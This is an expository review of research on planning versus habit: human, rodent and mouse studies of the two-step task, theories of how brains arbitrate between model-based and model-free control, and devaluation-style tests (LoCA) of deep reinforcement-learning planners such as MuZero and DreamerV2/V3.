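In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) studied how people learn from experience alone, without instructions. They gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified task with four circles on a screen. The volunteers had to work out what the arrow keys did and where each choice led. In the first session of 300 trials, receiving a coin made them much more likely to repeat their first choice, and the transition made no clear difference. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 showed clear evidence of planning. Slowing the game down hardly helped, as only 3 of another 20 people were planning by the third session.

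The researchers then explained the task's structure to some of the volunteers before a fourth session. Among those who had not been planning, 21 of the 41 who heard the explanation began to plan, compared with 1 of the 16 who continued without it. Forty-six people with obsessive-compulsive disorder had learned less about the structure from experience than the healthy volunteers, but the explanation increased their planning by a similar amount. Someone with a low planning score may therefore be able to plan well once they know the structure.

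These findings support Feher da Silva and Hare's view that people's understanding of the task shapes their choices, but not the idea that people always plan. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested three models of planners with mistaken beliefs on the choices people made before the explanation, and all three fitted worse than the usual models. A planner with some other mistaken belief might fit better, but the volunteers repeated rewarded choices from the start, as direct reinforcement predicts.

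Knowing the structure doesn't guarantee planning either. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020), 57 people had to move a computer cursor down the screen before the second-stage picture appeared. They could save time by moving towards the side where they expected it to appear. All but one reliably moved towards the more likely side, so they had evidently learned the transitions. Yet the average weight on planning was only 0.24. Even in blocks of trials where the estimated weight was zero, almost everyone moved the cursor as if they knew where their choice would lead.

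One explanation is that planning wasn't worth the effort, since people who planned more in this task did not earn significantly more. In another version, where fixed patterns determined the second stage and planners did earn more, the average weight rose to 0.41. People may also learn to prepare their next hand movement through a separate process from the one that makes the choice. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found that people responded faster after common transitions (399 milliseconds) than after rare ones (514 milliseconds) during the same session in which their choices showed no sign of planning.

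A lack of planning in the two-step task is therefore weak evidence that someone can't plan. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) found little planning in the task among patients with brain damage or healthy people of similar age. But in a board game where players try to get four pieces in a row, patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes played worse than both comparison groups. A model of their moves suggested that they looked fewer moves ahead and overlooked more of what was on the board.

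Individual scores are also noisy. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, analysed data from 554 young people who did the task twice, on average about a year and a half apart. The two estimates of a person's planning weight correlated at between 0.14 and 0.21, depending on how the researchers calculated the correlation. For the interaction between reward and transition, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.40. Some participants may really have changed in that time, but measurement was also a problem. In simulations with 200 trials, the weight estimated from choices correlated at only 0.61 with the weight that had generated them.

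Including response times raised that figure to 0.90, and a combined measure of choices and response times correlated at 0.75 between the two tests. Small studies can still miss large differences. Shahar and colleagues used both measures in simulated experiments that compared two groups of 30 people over 200 trials each, and the experiments detected a large difference in planning only 11.5% of the time.

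### Rats, mice and transition reversals

Researchers have adapted the task for rats, mice and monkeys, which can't receive instructions and usually need long training. Miller, Botvinick and Brody published a rat version in 2017. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes a form in which a rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. Each choice port makes one outcome port available on 80% of trials and a second one available on the other 20%. The rat then pokes into the available port, which gives water either 80% or 20% of the time, and these chances reverse without warning.

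Miller, Botvinick and Brody found that rats relied mostly on planning, with little sign of model-free learning. They also injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, silencing either area reduced planning. The hippocampal result fits the idea that rats use the hippocampus to look ahead, since it contains the place cells whose activity sweeps ahead of a rat at a junction.

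However, the transitions stay the same throughout each rat's training, so an animal could learn the latent-state agent's rule and look like a planner. The drug experiments don't rule this out, because a rat might also need its hippocampus to track which port has been giving rewards. Rats may also misunderstand the task. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* describes another version, in which some second-stage states shared a physical location and some rats may have confused them.

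In 2015, Akam and colleagues proposed reversing the transitions from time to time as a remedy. Suppose A has always led mainly to box a, but after a reversal it leads mainly to box b. If box b is now the good one, the latent-state agent follows its usual rule and chooses B, which takes it to the bad box on most trials. A planner that keeps its knowledge of the transitions up to date chooses A. An agent with fixed responses could still succeed if it inferred both which box was good and which way the transitions ran, and stored a response for each of the four combinations. Reversals therefore make the shortcut much harder to learn, but not impossible.

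In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) tested mice in this way. A mouse chose between a top and a bottom port, and then the left or right port lit up and sometimes gave water. The chances of water and the transitions from the first port to the second changed in blocks averaging about 64 trials. After three weeks of training, 17 mice completed 230,237 trials. In blocks where one option was better, they were choosing it 68% of the time by the end, and they adapted faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did.

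Planning produces a different pattern of choices when transitions can reverse. A planner chooses the port it expects to lead to the better side. A common transition confirms that expectation, while a rare one suggests that the transitions may have changed. The planner is therefore more likely to repeat a choice after a common transition, whether or not it received water. The mice did this, although they showed no clear interaction between reward and transition on the next trial. A mixture of planning and model-free learning fitted their choices best, with additional terms for features such as forgetting and repetition. Mice trained with fixed transitions behaved very differently, which suggests that they had found another strategy. This makes the rat results with fixed transitions harder to interpret.

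The researchers then recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the middle of the front of the brain. Around the time of each choice, activity reflected which side port the choice would probably lead to under the current transitions. After the side port lit up, activity reflected whether the transition had been common or rare. Signals about water also depended strongly on which port had delivered it, which is information a planner would need.

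To test whether the mice needed this activity, the researchers used light to silence the area on one trial in six, from the moment the mouse learned whether it had won water until its next choice. In 11 mice, the silencing reduced the effect of the transition on the next choice but didn't change the effect of reward. The reduction was larger in mice that relied more on planning, with a correlation of −0.91. In a simpler task, where planning and model-free learning lead to much the same choices, silencing the area had a very small effect.

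Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also gave 42 people a version with transition reversals, and most of them found it too complex. The mice managed it after weeks of practice, but the people had only one day.

### Which results need two learners

A weight of 0.39 in the original task doesn't establish that people have a separate model-free learner. The interaction between reward and transition shows that people used what they knew about the transitions, but a planner with a mistaken model could also have produced the effect of reward. The people who began to plan after an explanation might have switched from one learner to another, or the explanation might have given a single learner a better model.

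The results from people without instructions are harder to attribute to mistaken planning, because these people repeated rewarded choices from the outset and models of mistaken planning fitted their behaviour poorly. The results show that people can learn from reward without using the transitions, but not that they continue to do so alongside planning once they know the task's structure. The replication with the magic-carpet story suggests that they do, but there is only weak evidence that this learning involves links between pictures and movements.

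For rats trained with fixed transitions, a single learner with a richer description of the task might be enough to explain the two-step pattern. An experimenter could test this by delivering a different drink at each outcome port and then making one of the drinks sickening. A rat that plans should start avoiding the choice that usually leads to that drink before tasting it again in the task. A rat that follows a rule such as "when the left port is giving rewards, choose the top port" should carry on as before, because the rule doesn't depend on which drink the rat will get.

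The silencing experiment in mice is the strongest two-step evidence for two separate influences on choice, since it weakened one and left the other intact. But a single learner could produce the same result if it temporarily could not use the latest transition but still credited its choice with the water. In the researchers' simulations, a pure planner also tended to repeat rewarded choices, so shutting down all planning should have reduced the effect of reward too. The silencing may therefore have disrupted only one part of planning. Stronger support for separate controllers comes from the devaluation experiments in which damage to different brain areas had opposite effects on whether rats kept working for food they no longer wanted.

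## How the brain might decide which system controls behaviour

When a rat comes to dislike its pellets after pressing for them hundreds of times, its world model implies that pressing is now pointless, but its cached value still favours pressing. If brains contain both kinds of controller, as the lesion experiments suggest, some process must determine which one controls the rat's behaviour. Researchers call this process *arbitration*. The weight w in the two-step task measures the result of arbitration, but doesn't show how the brain reaches it.

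### Relying on the more certain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain should use the controller whose estimates are likely to be more accurate. In their model, both controllers learn the value of each action and how uncertain that value is, measured as a variance. The value with the smaller variance then guides the choice.

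The two variances shrink at different speeds. A planner makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about where an action leads improves every plan that includes the action. A caching learner builds its estimates on other estimates, which may be poor, so its values start out much less certain. But a brain has to take shortcuts when it searches through possible futures, and practice doesn't remove the errors they introduce. Looking up a cached value requires no search, so the value's uncertainty can keep falling.

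Suppose that after n rewards the variance is 4/n for the cached value of pressing and 1/n + 0.01 for the planner's value, where 0.01 is the error from searching. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Rewards earned | Variance of the cached value | Variance of the planner's value | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.020 | Planner |
| 300 | 0.013 | 0.013 | Neither has the advantage |
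| 500 | 0.008 | 0.012 | Cached value |

If the rat has had 100 rewards when the pellets become sickening, the planner is in control and the rat presses less. If it has had 500, the cached value is in control and the rat keeps pressing, as overtrained rats did in Adams's experiment. The model also explains why habits appear long after the cached value has levelled off, because control depends on how certain the value is, not how high.

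Each step of search adds error, so the planner should keep control for longer over actions close to the food. Training on several actions with several rewards should also delay habits, because the animal gets less experience of each. This fits with Colwill and Rescorla, who found no overtraining effect in rats trained this way. However, the number of rewards doesn't explain why interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules.

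### Tracking recent mistakes

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed a rule that uses the size of each controller's recent prediction errors. For the model-free controller, these are reward prediction errors, whether positive or negative. For the planner, they are *state prediction errors*, which measure how surprising the last transition was:

state prediction error = 1 − P(s′ | s, a)

The planner's error is one minus the probability it gave to the state that followed, so the error is 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 0.9 if it was 10%. A controller counts as reliable if its recent errors are small, and control shifts towards the more reliable one. People should therefore plan less when transitions become hard to predict, and more when cached values predict rewards badly.

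Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty scanned people's brains during a two-stage choice task. Activity in two frontal areas, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked how reliable each controller was and how the two compared. When people planned more, these areas were negatively coupled with regions that represent model-free values, but not positively coupled with those that represent model-based values. This suggests that the model-free controller runs by default and that arbitration works by suppressing it. The scans show only correlations, so they can't show that these areas perform the arbitration.

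Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, a doctoral thesis from the California Institute of Technology, tested the rule by changing the size of the errors. In an online game, 452 people chose between two spaceships. Each ship usually flew to one of two planets, where it reached one of two landing pads and the player might receive points. Ding changed three things at different times:

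- The rewards ranged either from 10 to 19 points or from 30 to 100. The larger range produced larger model-free prediction errors.
- The landing pad was either fairly predictable (90% to 10%) or completely unpredictable (50% to 50%). The average state prediction error of a planner that knew these chances would be 0.18 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.
- The chance of a reward depended either on where the ship landed or only on which ship the player had chosen. In the second case, a planner that still assumed that the destination mattered would make larger errors in predicting rewards.

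Ding measured planning by how much a rare transition changed the player's next choice. As the theory predicts, this effect was larger when model-free errors were large, when landing pads were predictable and when rewards depended on the destination. The results for model-free errors and rewards were replicated in another 226 people, but the result for predictable landing pads fell just short of statistical significance.

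The second result may have been weak because both pads on a planet had the same chance of a reward, so players had no reason to prefer one. The third result has a simpler explanation than arbitration. If the reward depends only on the ship, a planner who has worked this out should also ignore the transition. The method would classify such a person as planning less, even though their world model had improved.

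### The price of planning

A planner may be accurate and still too slow. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that an animal plans only when the likely improvement in its choice is worth more than the time it takes. The model estimates this improvement from the cached values and their uncertainty. It then compares the result with the cost of the delay:

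plan if: expected gain from knowing an action's true value > average reward per second × seconds of planning

Suppose a rat has cached a value of 0.6 for the left lever, and the right lever is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8. Without further thought, the rat should press left, since the right lever's average is only 0.5. If it knew the right lever's true value, it would switch half the time and gain 0.2 when it did, so the expected gain is 0.1. If planning takes two seconds and the rat normally gets a pellet worth 1 every 100 seconds, it loses 0.02 of reward by waiting, which is less than the expected gain, so it should plan.

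After more training, the rat might have narrowed the right lever's value to either 0.45 or 0.55. Both are below the left lever's 0.6, so planning couldn't change the choice and the rat should press left immediately. This is another way to explain the effect of overtraining, and it also predicts that responses get faster as habits form. If the right lever's value is instead either 0.55 or 0.65, the expected gain from planning is 0.025, which is still enough to justify the time it takes. Animals with two equally good options should therefore stay sensitive to outcomes even after long training.

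Ding tested whether people plan more when the options are close in value by comparing periods when the two ships had similar chances of a reward with periods when one was much better. People did not plan more when the chances were similar, in either the original sample or the second one. But the comparison did not control for how uncertain people were about the values, which also affects the expected gain from planning. The theory was also meant to explain devaluation tests, which may not measure the same thing as the two-step task.

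Kool and colleagues take a broader view of planning's drawbacks, which include using limited mental resources that could go to other tasks. When people had to remember two numbers during a trial of the two-step task, their choices showed almost no sign of planning on that trial. Magnetic stimulation that disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in demanding mental tasks, also made people rely more on model-free control. In other experiments, people avoided demanding tasks when they could, unless the reward was large enough.

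In this cost-benefit proposal, the brain tracks the average reward that each controller earns in the current task, subtracts a penalty for effort from the planner's average, and favours the controller with the higher result. In Akam and colleagues' reduced two-step task, for example, the simulated planner won 0.055 more coins a trial than the model-free learner. If the effort of planning is equivalent to losing 0.1 coins a trial, planning isn't worthwhile. If each coin becomes worth five times as much, the benefit rises to the equivalent of 0.275 of the original coins, and planning becomes worthwhile.

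This logic requires a task in which planning helps. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, confirmed that planning doesn't help in the original two-step task, whatever the player's learning rate and however randomly they choose. Two later versions of the task had much the same problem.

They then designed a task in which planning does earn more points. Players see one of two pairs of rockets. In each pair, one rocket always flies to the first planet and the other always to the second. A single alien on each planet gives or takes away points, and the amount drifts over time. As in the experiment with faces and tools, only a planner can apply what it learns from one pair to the other. With no rare transitions and no second choice, the first choice matters more. The number of points is also more informative than a coin or an empty box.

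People relied more on planning in this task than in the original. The samples were large (206 people in the original task and 199 in the new one), but the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, transitions in the new task never vary, which makes them easier to learn. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, therefore changed the stakes within a task. Higher stakes led people to plan more when planning earned more than model-free control, but made no difference when the two earned the same.

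Ding's first result was that larger rewards led to more planning. Because the two strategies earned equal amounts in Ding's game, a cost-benefit rule predicts that raising the stakes would not change how much players planned. The result therefore favours reliability tracking, which explains the increase by larger prediction errors, unless players wrongly believed that planning would earn them more.

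### Learning when to plan

Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) asked in *When models matter* whether people can learn from their surroundings which strategy to use. They recruited 144 psychology students for the rocket task and analysed data from 140. In the first 125 trials, the pair of rockets stayed the same from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group and switched 80% of the time for the other. Frequent switches make planning more useful. The researchers told neither group about the difference.

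Both groups then played another 125 trials under identical conditions, with the same pair appearing half the time. The students who had experienced frequent switches planned more, by 0.4 standard deviations, so they must have carried something over from the first half.

It is less clear what the students carried over. Held and colleagues simulated 500 players in each environment. The weight on planning correlated with total points at only 0.17 when the pairs usually switched, and at 0.04 when they usually repeated. Even in the first environment, planning accounted for only about 3% of the variation in points, so students would have struggled to notice its benefit from their scores. Those whose pairs usually switched may simply have become better at planning, because they had about 100 chances to transfer what they knew from one pair to the other, compared with about 25 in the other group.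 They were also less inclined to repeat the same choices regardless of reward, which suggests that the first half had changed more than how they weighed the effort of planning against its benefits.

### A challenge to arbitration itself

All these proposals assume that a model-free learner competes with the planner, and the cost-benefit proposal also assumes that planning takes more effort. Researchers disputed both assumptions in 2023. They argued that the mixture of model-based and model-free prediction errors that Daw and colleagues reported in the ventral striatum probably resulted from flaws in earlier analyses. They found no model-free prediction errors there when they used methods they considered more appropriate.

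Prediction-error signals are hard to isolate because the errors rise and fall with the reward itself. Suppose someone receives a coin worth 1. The error is 0.8 if they expected 0.2, and 0.3 if they expected 0.7. A brain area that responds equally in both cases will still be more active after a coin than after no coin, so its activity will correlate with prediction errors. To show that the area signals these errors, researchers also have to show that its response to the same reward shrinks as expectations rise.

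The same researchers found that instructions that led people to plan more correctly also reduced their mental effort. If this is right, people don't need to balance accurate planning against its difficulty. They could save effort by understanding the task and using only a planner.

Ding replied with brain scans of 179 people. All had received detailed, story-based instructions, but not all of them became planners. A statistical procedure based on their choices and response times classed 44 as planners, 33 as model-free and 40 as a mixture. The other 62 appeared to use neither strategy.

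Prediction errors in the left ventral striatum followed the planner's predictions, while those in the right caudate, another part of the striatum, followed the model-free ones. The reply agrees with the critics that there is no clear model-free signal in the ventral striatum, but reports one in the caudate. The evidence is modest, since the model-free signal fell just short of statistical significance when averaged over the whole caudate.

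The published version, *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly* (Ding, Cockburn and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which represents how much people value their options. Model-free value signals appeared there whichever strategy people used, but model-based signals were strong only in people who planned. This fits the idea that a model-free controller always runs in the background.

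However, in the version of the analysis in Ding's thesis, the model-free learner learned how many points each reward was worth, while the planner learned only whether a reward had occurred. A brain area whose activity tracked the number of points would therefore look model-free, even if a planner were using that information. The people who didn't plan also had weaker state prediction errors, the signals a brain needs to learn transitions. Some of them may have had a poor world model, in which case they had no useful planner to rely on, however arbitration worked.

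The finding about effort doesn't show that planning is always easy. The two-step task requires people to look only one step ahead, and much of its difficulty may lie in working out the rules. A clear story removes that difficulty, but it wouldn't make a ten-step plan easy. The memory and stimulation experiments still suggest that planning uses limited resources, although their participants might not have fully understood the task.

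### Cooperation between planning and caching

The controllers might also work together. A brain that corrects its cached values by replay, as Dyna does, would have to decide what to replay and when, but wouldn't need to decide which controller to trust at the moment of choice.

This idea predicts that a pause before a test should help people adjust to a change, and that distracting them while they learn about the change should make adjusting harder, even without a distraction at the test. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) found both effects when they changed the rewards late in a sequence and tested people's first choice. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, people's brain activity during breaks resembled their activity in earlier parts of the task. Those who showed more of this apparent replay were more likely to change their choices afterwards. Neither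 experiment rules out planning at the moment of choice, since people may have used the breaks to think.

A planner can also search a few steps ahead and use cached values beyond that. How far it searches determines which changes it can detect. At the junction with corridors, the learner that looked one step ahead missed the food's loss of value, but would have detected it by looking one step further. Keramati, Smittenaar, Dolan and Dayan (2016) found evidence of this strategy in a task with three steps. People under time pressure looked fewer steps ahead, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy may set the depth of a single search instead of selecting one of two controllers.

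Habits can serve plans in other ways. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic before leaving work and then uses the information to plan a route. *Hierarchical Action Control* also argues that habits and planning work together, whereas the usual view is that a habit takes over once it becomes stronger than knowledge of the outcome. On this account, an animal can select a well-practised sequence of actions to reach a goal, then carry it out without evaluating each step.

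Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, derive both kinds of behaviour from one objective. Their simulated agent has a flexible policy, π, and a simpler default policy, π₀. Training maximises

E[R] − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E[R] is the agent's expected total reward. L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy, L(π | π₀) measures how far the flexible policy departs from it, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. The default policy comes to contain simple behaviour that is useful most of the time. The flexible policy departs from it when the extra reward justifies the extra complexity.

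In one simulation, a cue told the agent which of two places to go to, and one place was the goal more often than the other. The complete agent could reach either. Without the flexible policy, it always went to the more common destination, much as some patients with frontal brain damage head for familiar places. The default policy had learned to ignore the cue. But following the cue doesn't require prediction, because the agent had practised going to both places. The simulation therefore shows how a simple default can override a current goal, but not that the flexible policy plans.

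### When a planner acts against its current goals

None of the four arbitration rules guarantees that an animal will use its world model when it most needs to. Consider again the rat whose pellets become sickening after long training. Each rule relies on information from before the change:

| Rule | What determines control | Why the rat keeps pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The variance of each value | Hundreds of consistent rewards have made the cached value very certain |
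| Speed against accuracy | The expected gain from planning | The cached values leave little doubt that pressing is best |
| Reliability | Recent prediction errors | Rewards were as predictable as usual, so model-free errors stayed small |
| Cost against benefit | The average reward from each controller | Planning earned no more than the cached value did |

The rat could find out that the controllers now give different results by making a plan and comparing them, but this would take the time and effort that arbitration is supposed to save. It might instead plan whenever it learns something new about an outcome. This could be one reason people respond so readily when an experimenter tells them that a treasure now costs money.

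Disagreement between the two controllers doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make people rely more on planning. In *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, Lei and Solway (2022) analysed four datasets from the two-step task, with 553 people after exclusions. The more the controllers disagreed about the values of the actions, the more cautiously people chose and the less they relied on planning. Lei and Solway had expected people to rely more on planning when the controllers favoured different actions and disagreed strongly about their values. They couldn't fully separate the effect of this disagreement from the effect of how far apart each controller's own two values were.

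Time pressure can also let an old response control behaviour. When Hardwick and colleagues hurried people who had practised extensively, the participants knew the new rule but still followed their old habits if they had too little time to apply it.

People have some control over how strongly habit influences their choices. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had to respond within 600 milliseconds, and a practised sequence sometimes suited their goal and sometimes conflicted with it. A model of their choices suggested that at least half of them adjusted the habit's influence to suit the situation.

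An animal that fails a devaluation test may therefore have both an accurate world model and an up-to-date goal.

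## Whether deep-learning planners adapt when rewards change

When a rat keeps working for food it no longer wants, researchers can only infer whether its world model was out of date or had no influence on the choice. An artificial agent is easier to examine because researchers can compare the reward its world model predicts at every position with the true reward. This has been useful because several well-known agents that plan with neural networks have failed a version of the devaluation test.

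### A devaluation test for artificial agents

The Local Change Adaptation test, or LoCA, comes from van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*. They modelled it on experiments that detect planning in people and animals, including the two-step task. A trial can end at either of two places, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. The agent goes through three phases:

| Phase | Where the agent starts | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
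|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Only near T1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Anywhere | 1 | 2 |

A one-way passage surrounds T1, so an agent that starts near T1 in the second phase can't leave the area. It learns that T1 now gives a reward of 1 but sees nothing outside that area, much like the learner that the experimenter carried to the devalued food room. The test is whether its policy in the rest of the environment changes to head for T2.

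In the grid version, each step multiplies later rewards by 0.97. During the first phase, T1 is the better destination even when it is 22 steps further away than T2, because 4 × 0.97²² is about 2.05. Once T1's reward drops to 1, T2 is better even when it is 22 steps further away. The grid is 25 squares long, so this drop changes the better destination from T1 to T2 for almost every square.

The original score, the LoCA regret, measures how much extra training an agent needs in the third phase before it reliably reaches T2. An ideal planner scores 0. In the grid, a simple planner scored 0 even after the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth, which made it take about eleven times as long to learn the task from scratch. Q-learning scored about 39,500 training steps. The test can therefore distinguish a planner from an agent that merely learns quickly.

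In 2022, Wan and colleagues simplified the scoring so that an agent passes if it collects close to the maximum possible reward in both of the first two phases. They don't grade an agent that never learned the original task, because its failure in the second phase wouldn't show how it adapts.

### The results from 2020 to 2022

DeepMind's MuZero had set records on Atari video games by using a neural network to predict possible futures and searching through them. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a classic problem in which a cart with a weak engine must climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was coming almost to rest at the bottom. MuZero adapted faster than a model-free learner, with a best score of about 2,240 steps compared with 7,300, but it fell well short of the ideal. Doubling the number of futures it simulated before each move made little difference.

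The researchers also tried PlaNet, which searches for a good sequence of actions inside its world model. They did not score it because it couldn't learn the original task, probably because reaching either end took 80 to 120 steps.

Wan and colleagues gave PlaNet an easier task, moving a two-jointed arm to one of two targets using camera images. They also tested DreamerV2, which trains its policy on imagined experience from its world model, much as Dyna retrains cached values. Both agents learned the first phase well but failed to adapt in the second.

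### Four ways to fail

Wan and colleagues traced these failures to four causes. They found two of them in the grid experiment described earlier, where only one of three nearly identical planners adapted.

One cause was updating values only for the state the agent occupied, and Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero looks ahead, but beyond the end of its search it relies on stored values, which it updates only for states along the paths it has actually taken.

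Another cause of poor adaptation was predicting several steps ahead while assuming the agent would act as it had before. In Van Seijen and colleagues' own grid, planners with one-step, two-step and five-step models had regrets of 1,680, 24,870 and 34,770 training steps. The five-step model was the fastest of the three when the planners learned the new task from scratch, so comparing only learning speed would have made the design that adapted worst look best.

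*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's world model predicts poorly for policies it did not encounter in training, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero partly avoids this problem by concentrating its search on actions its policy already favours, where the model is more accurate. But after a destination is devalued, this would still direct the search towards it.

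The third and fourth causes involve memory. Deep-learning agents usually keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience, and train their networks on random samples from it. When the reward at T1 drops from 4 to 1, the buffer still contains many visits with a reward of 4. If it holds equal numbers of old and new visits, the average reward is 2.5, so T1 still looks better than T2. The average falls below T2's reward of 2 only when there are more than two new visits for each old one. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found this kind of error in DreamerV2. At the end of the second phase, an agent with a large buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1.

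If the buffer is cleared, the agent trains only on experience from around T1. Its prediction there becomes correct, but it loses what it had learned about T2 and the rest of the environment. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because a neural network uses many of the same internal settings for different inputs, so training on one part of the environment can change its predictions for another. A table avoids this problem because it stores each state separately.

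To see whether they could avoid all four failures, Wan and colleagues built a version of Dyna with a simple linear model, in which learning about one state affected predictions for only a few others. This version adapted almost perfectly, but a neural-network version of the same design did not, even after they tried different buffer sizes and gave rewarding experiences extra weight. With longer training in the second phase, the neural-network version eventually forgot T2's reward completely.

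### Forgetting only what has changed

An ordinary buffer discards its oldest entries wherever they came from, so a long stay near T1 eventually pushes out all experience from elsewhere. To prevent this, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues discard old experience only from near the place where new experience arrives.

The agent first needs to know which states are near each other. From random exploration at the start of training, it learns to represent each state as a point, with states one action apart close together and other states further away. Each new experience then goes through three steps:

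1. The agent finds the stored experiences that began within a set distance of the new one.
2. If there are already enough of them, it deletes the oldest.
3. It stores the new experience.

New visits to T1, with a reward of 1, therefore replace the old visits with a reward of 4, while the agent's experience of T2 stays in the buffer. Deep-learning versions of Dyna with this buffer adapted on both Mountain Car and a small grid presented as images. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 experiences at the end, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed to adapt.

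In the small grid, agents with very large ordinary buffers adapted at first, while new visits to T1 outnumbered the old ones and enough experience of other places remained. They got worse as the buffer discarded that experience too. An agent can therefore pass or fail depending on when researchers test it.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of experience, so deleting single entries would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead kept the sequences and erased the outdated rewards. Both agents then adapted, and DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 without forgetting the reward at T2. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses models that each cover only part of the environment. PlaNet and Dreamer agents adapted with partial models, while the ordinary versions again failed.

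These results show that the failures are not inherent in deep learning. But the tasks were small, and reaching a target with the arm took only about 25 actions on average. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also changed only the rewards. If a door closed, two neighbouring states might no longer be close, and the agent would have to relearn which experiences to discard.

### Goals built into the world model

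More recent agents still have some of these problems. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) uses DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, as its main comparison. DreamerV3 learns to predict rewards and observations together, so its internal description of the world depends partly on the task it was learning. Rewards shape this description even more in MuZero and in TD-MPC, another widely used planner.

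The researchers trained DreamerV3 in five environments. Four were sets of rooms with a goal in the top-right room, and the fifth was the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They then moved the goal to the opposite side of the map. To help DreamerV3 adapt, they replaced the old rewards in its stored experience with those of the new task. This made the test easier than LoCA, because the agent received correct rewards for the whole environment. DreamerV3 trained a new reward predictor and a new policy on this data, but it adapted only in the smallest set of rooms, and only when the researchers let the rest of its world model change too.

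Two of the four complete failures are hard to interpret, because DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in the larger grid or in Sokoban. The failures in the two three-dimensional environments are better evidence, because DreamerV3 had learned the original task in both.

Tamassia and colleagues propose a world model with a replaceable goal. Its network predicts a few facts that matter for the task, such as the agent's coordinates, and an explicit rule turns those facts into a reward. If the model predicts a 90% chance that the agent will be in the goal's column and an 80% chance that it will be in the goal's row, the predicted chance of reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A person can change the goal by entering new coordinates.

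Without further training, a planner using this model succeeded in 75.6% of attempts at new tasks. Its success rate was 69.6% when the relevant facts were labelled in only some places during training. A planner with a perfect simulator and the same limit on search succeeded in 79.3% of attempts, so most of the failures probably came from too little search rather than errors in the model. In the larger three-dimensional environment, the planner never reached the most distant goals.

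Replacing the reward rule resembles telling people that a treasure now costs them money, because the agent doesn't have to discover the new value for itself. Someone must also choose in advance which facts the model predicts. If a new goal depended on the colour of a room and the model predicted only coordinates, replacing the rule wouldn't help.

Agents that plan in language have a similar difficulty. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge how close an agent was to its goal in five text-based environments. These reward models' error rose by 138% in unfamiliar environments. One trained on household tasks did worse on a shopping website than a baseline that predicted steady progress.

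Shen and colleagues instead used a language model to list the objects in a situation and their properties, then compared the list with the stated goal to estimate the reward. On household tasks, an agent that planned with these estimates had a success rate 21.64 percentage points higher than one that acted without planning. A reward model trained on all five environments was still slightly more accurate, so separating the goal from the description of the world helps mainly in unfamiliar settings.

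### Keeping the goal while relearning the world

In the opposite case, a robot's body or surroundings change but its task stays the same. In *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the part of the network that evaluates predicted states stays fixed while the part that predicts the effects of actions continues to learn. The agent receives no rewards after the change, so it can improve only by learning what its actions now do.

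Zhang and colleagues tested eight changes across four simulated tasks, including altered controls and delayed responses. After 500 trials, prediction errors had fallen by 83% on average. The best planning scores averaged 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.267 for the same planner without updates. The updated planner also did better overall than a policy-gradient learner that received the true rewards during the same trials. These results are direct evidence that a world model can help an agent adjust when its actions have new effects.

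But the same design would fail LoCA, because an agent with fixed evaluations would keep predicting a reward of 4 at T1 no matter how often it received 1.

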